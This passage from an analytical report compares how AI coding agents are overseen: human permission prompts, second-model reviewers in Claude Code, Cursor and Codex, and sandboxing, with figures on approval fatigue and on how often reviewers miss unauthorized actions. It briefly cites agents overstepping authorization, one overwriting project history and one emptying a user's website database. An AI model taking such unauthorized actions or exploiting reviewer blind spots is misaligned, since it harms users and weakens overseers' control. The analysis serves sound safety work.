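The figures in the table below come from different products and use different units. The Cursor figures are from Gomes and McPeak's *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*. The figures for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, are from OpenAI's account of a feature also called Auto-review. In both products, a second model reviews risky actions in place of the user.

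| Figure | What it counts | Publisher |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | Agents' tool calls that appeared irreversible, out of 998,481 made through Anthropic's programming interface | Anthropic |
| 80% | Calls in the same sample from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as limited permissions | Anthropic |
| 73% | Calls in the same sample with some apparent human involvement | Anthropic |
| 93% | Permission prompts that Claude Code users accepted | Anthropic |
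| 0.4% | Ordinary actions that Claude Code's automatic approval wrongly blocked, out of 10,000 by Anthropic employees | Anthropic |
| 17% | Real actions beyond what the user had authorized that automatic approval missed, out of 52 | Anthropic |
| 5.7% | Invented attempts to send private data out that automatic approval missed, out of 1,000 | Anthropic |
| About 4% | Actions that Cursor's reviewer blocked, out of those it reviewed | Gomes and McPeak |
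| About 7% | Cursor chats with automatic review that interrupted the user at least once | Gomes and McPeak |
| About 99% | Actions that Codex's reviewer approved, out of those it reviewed | OpenAI |

The 0.8% is roughly 8,000 irreversible calls, and Anthropic gave sending an email to a customer as an example. It did not count deletions separately. Claude classified each call from its context, and Anthropic could not always tell a real action from a test. The sample dates from late 2025 and early 2026, when nearly half of all calls were for software engineering, and agents have since taken on more work.

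A small share of calls can still affect many tasks. If the 0.8% of calls that are irreversible were spread evenly, a task that took 200 calls would have an 80% chance of including at least one. They are surely not spread evenly, because reading files takes many calls and sending the result takes one. But an agent without irreversible actions could still lose more than 0.8% of its usefulness, because the email at the end may be the whole point of the task.

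Human involvement is probably below 73%, because Claude sometimes detected a person where there was none. The 80% could be too low, because customers may have safeguards that Anthropic cannot see.

### Approval by a person

By default, Claude Code asks for permission before it runs most commands or changes a file. This safeguard can work very well when the user reads the request, understands it and knows what is on the disk. It needs no list of forbidden commands, and it lets an agent do things that a fixed rule would have to prohibit.

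Anthropic takes the 93% acceptance rate as a sign of approval fatigue, in which people click without reading. The rate alone doesn't prove this, because most of the requests may have deserved approval. Codex's automatic reviewer, which doesn't get fatigued, approves an even larger share of a different selection of requests. To measure how well people guard against accidents, a researcher would need to know how many dangerous requests they accepted, which Anthropic's figures don't show. But Anthropic says that fatigue appeared within weeks of Claude Code's release, and the company had little to gain from admitting it.

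Users also need to understand a command to judge whether to approve it. A programmer can usually tell whether a command deletes only temporary files, but an office worker using Cowork probably cannot. This is why Anthropic gave Cowork a fixed boundary instead of relying on its users to judge commands.

Experienced users more often let the agent act without asking permission. Among people who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times, about 20% of sessions ran with every action approved automatically. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between user messages) compared with 5% for newcomers. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each step to watching the whole job. Watching can catch an agent that is slowly going wrong, but a person cannot interrupt a deletion that takes seconds. Few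 people watch a screen for as long as the longest turns last. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the length exceeded by only one turn in a thousand rose from under 25 minutes to over 45.

Some users turn off permission checks completely, which Claude Code allows through an option with the word "dangerously" in its name. Other users write broad rules that allow any shell command or any script. Anthropic found these rules common enough that its automatic approval mode suspends them, because they would let the most damaging commands run without review. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar choice in Codex, where users could accept frequent requests for approval or choose Full Access, which removed the interruptions along with much of the oversight. Claw Times, an online newsletter, reported that OpenAI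 had seen its own developers switch to Full Access, write overly broad rules, or approve actions they did not understand.

The German machine surveys found much the same behavior in factories. The agent figures are weaker evidence of danger, because a session without approval prompts may be running in a sandbox, where it can do little harm. Anthropic designed one of its sandboxes so that Claude Code could run there unattended. The 40% is the share of sessions without approval prompts, and the share without any protection is presumably smaller.

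### Approval by a second model

A second model can review an agent's actions without getting tired. Claude Code's version, called auto mode, works in stages:

1. Tools that can only read, and edits within the project folder, go ahead without review.
2. A fast filter looks at every other action, such as a shell command, and flags anything doubtful.
3. The reviewing model thinks through each flagged action at greater length and either allows or blocks it.
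4. When it blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer method. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent stops and a person has to decide.

The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the material the agent has read. The agent therefore cannot use its explanations to persuade the reviewer to make a bad decision, and instructions injected into a web page never reach the reviewer directly.

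Anthropic had to choose between safety and convenience when it set up the stages. On its own, the fast filter missed only 6.6% of the unauthorized actions, but it would have blocked 850 of the 10,000 ordinary ones. Adding the slower stage reduced the wrong blocks to 40 but raised the misses to 17%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change had not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

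The 17% miss rate comes from only nine of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Over 10,000 visits in the earlier cost comparison, a guard that misses 17% of mistakes would leave an expected loss of $6,800, and removing deletion would be cheaper if clients wanted fewer than 136 deletions. That threshold falls to 72 at a 9% miss rate and rises to 240 at 30%. These estimates assume that auto mode catches mistaken deletions as often as other unauthorized actions, but Anthropic did not test mistaken deletions separately.

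Anthropic describes auto mode as a large improvement for people who would otherwise skip every check, but arguably worse for anyone who reads each request carefully. It advises against replacing careful human review with auto mode on important systems.

Cursor's reviewer can open files before it decides, because a command to run a script reveals little about what the script does. Gomes and McPeak found that the model sometimes allowed an action in six trials and blocked the same action in four, and they treated such cases as a sign that the instructions were unclear. They compared the 7% of chats that were interrupted with the roughly 40% of actions that had previously been blocked for some business customers. The improvement is hard to measure because the first figure is a share of chats and the second is a share of actions. They did not publish how many dangerous actions the reviewer let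 through. In its summary of Codex, OpenAI says only that the Codex reviewer still catches "many" of the actions people would want stopped.

Codex combines removal with a reviewer. According to OpenAI's documentation, the agent normally works in a sandbox that lets it either read files only or write within its workspace. It needs the reviewer's approval only to go beyond those limits. OpenAI reports that sessions stop for a person about 200 times less often than they do with manual approval. This is partly due to the sandbox, because most actions run inside it without review.

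A reviewing model works better than a fixed restriction when a job is unpredictable. It can allow an unusual deletion that the user clearly asked for, even if nobody foresaw it and wrote a rule for it. However, the model's errors are just as hard to foresee. For the survey agent, a reviewer could add only a second line of defense to a read-only account.

### What makers and public agencies advise

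Both large developers advise restricting agents before relying on approval. OpenAI's *Auto-review* recommends that users who see too many routine requests first adjust the sandbox, for example by adding a specific folder where the agent may write, rather than teach the reviewer to approve the requests. Anthropic advises developers to limit what the agent's surroundings allow before trying to influence the model's behavior, and recommends stronger isolation for users who are less able to judge what an agent is doing. Putting restriction first roughly follows the order in ISO 12100, although a sandbox with a writable folder only reduces the hazard of deletion.

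The Australian Signals Directorate's advice on repetitive tasks can mean not using an agent at all, which goes further than withholding a tool. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre wants organizations to reduce the impact of prompt injection. NIST has a project on how agents identify themselves and what they may access, which includes credentials, the problem in the PocketOS case.

Anthropic argues that governments should not require a person to approve every action, because this would add friction without necessarily making agents safer. The company has an interest in opposing such a rule, which would make its products less convenient, but its evidence that people tire of prompts supports the argument. Yao proposes a much less demanding rule that would require confirmation only before irreversible or otherwise serious actions. If 0.8% of calls are irreversible, an agent that makes 500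 calls a day would request confirmation for about four irreversible calls, few enough for a person to read each request. However, the agent would have to identify those calls in advance, and the agent that emptied its user's website database had misidentified the operation as a comparison.
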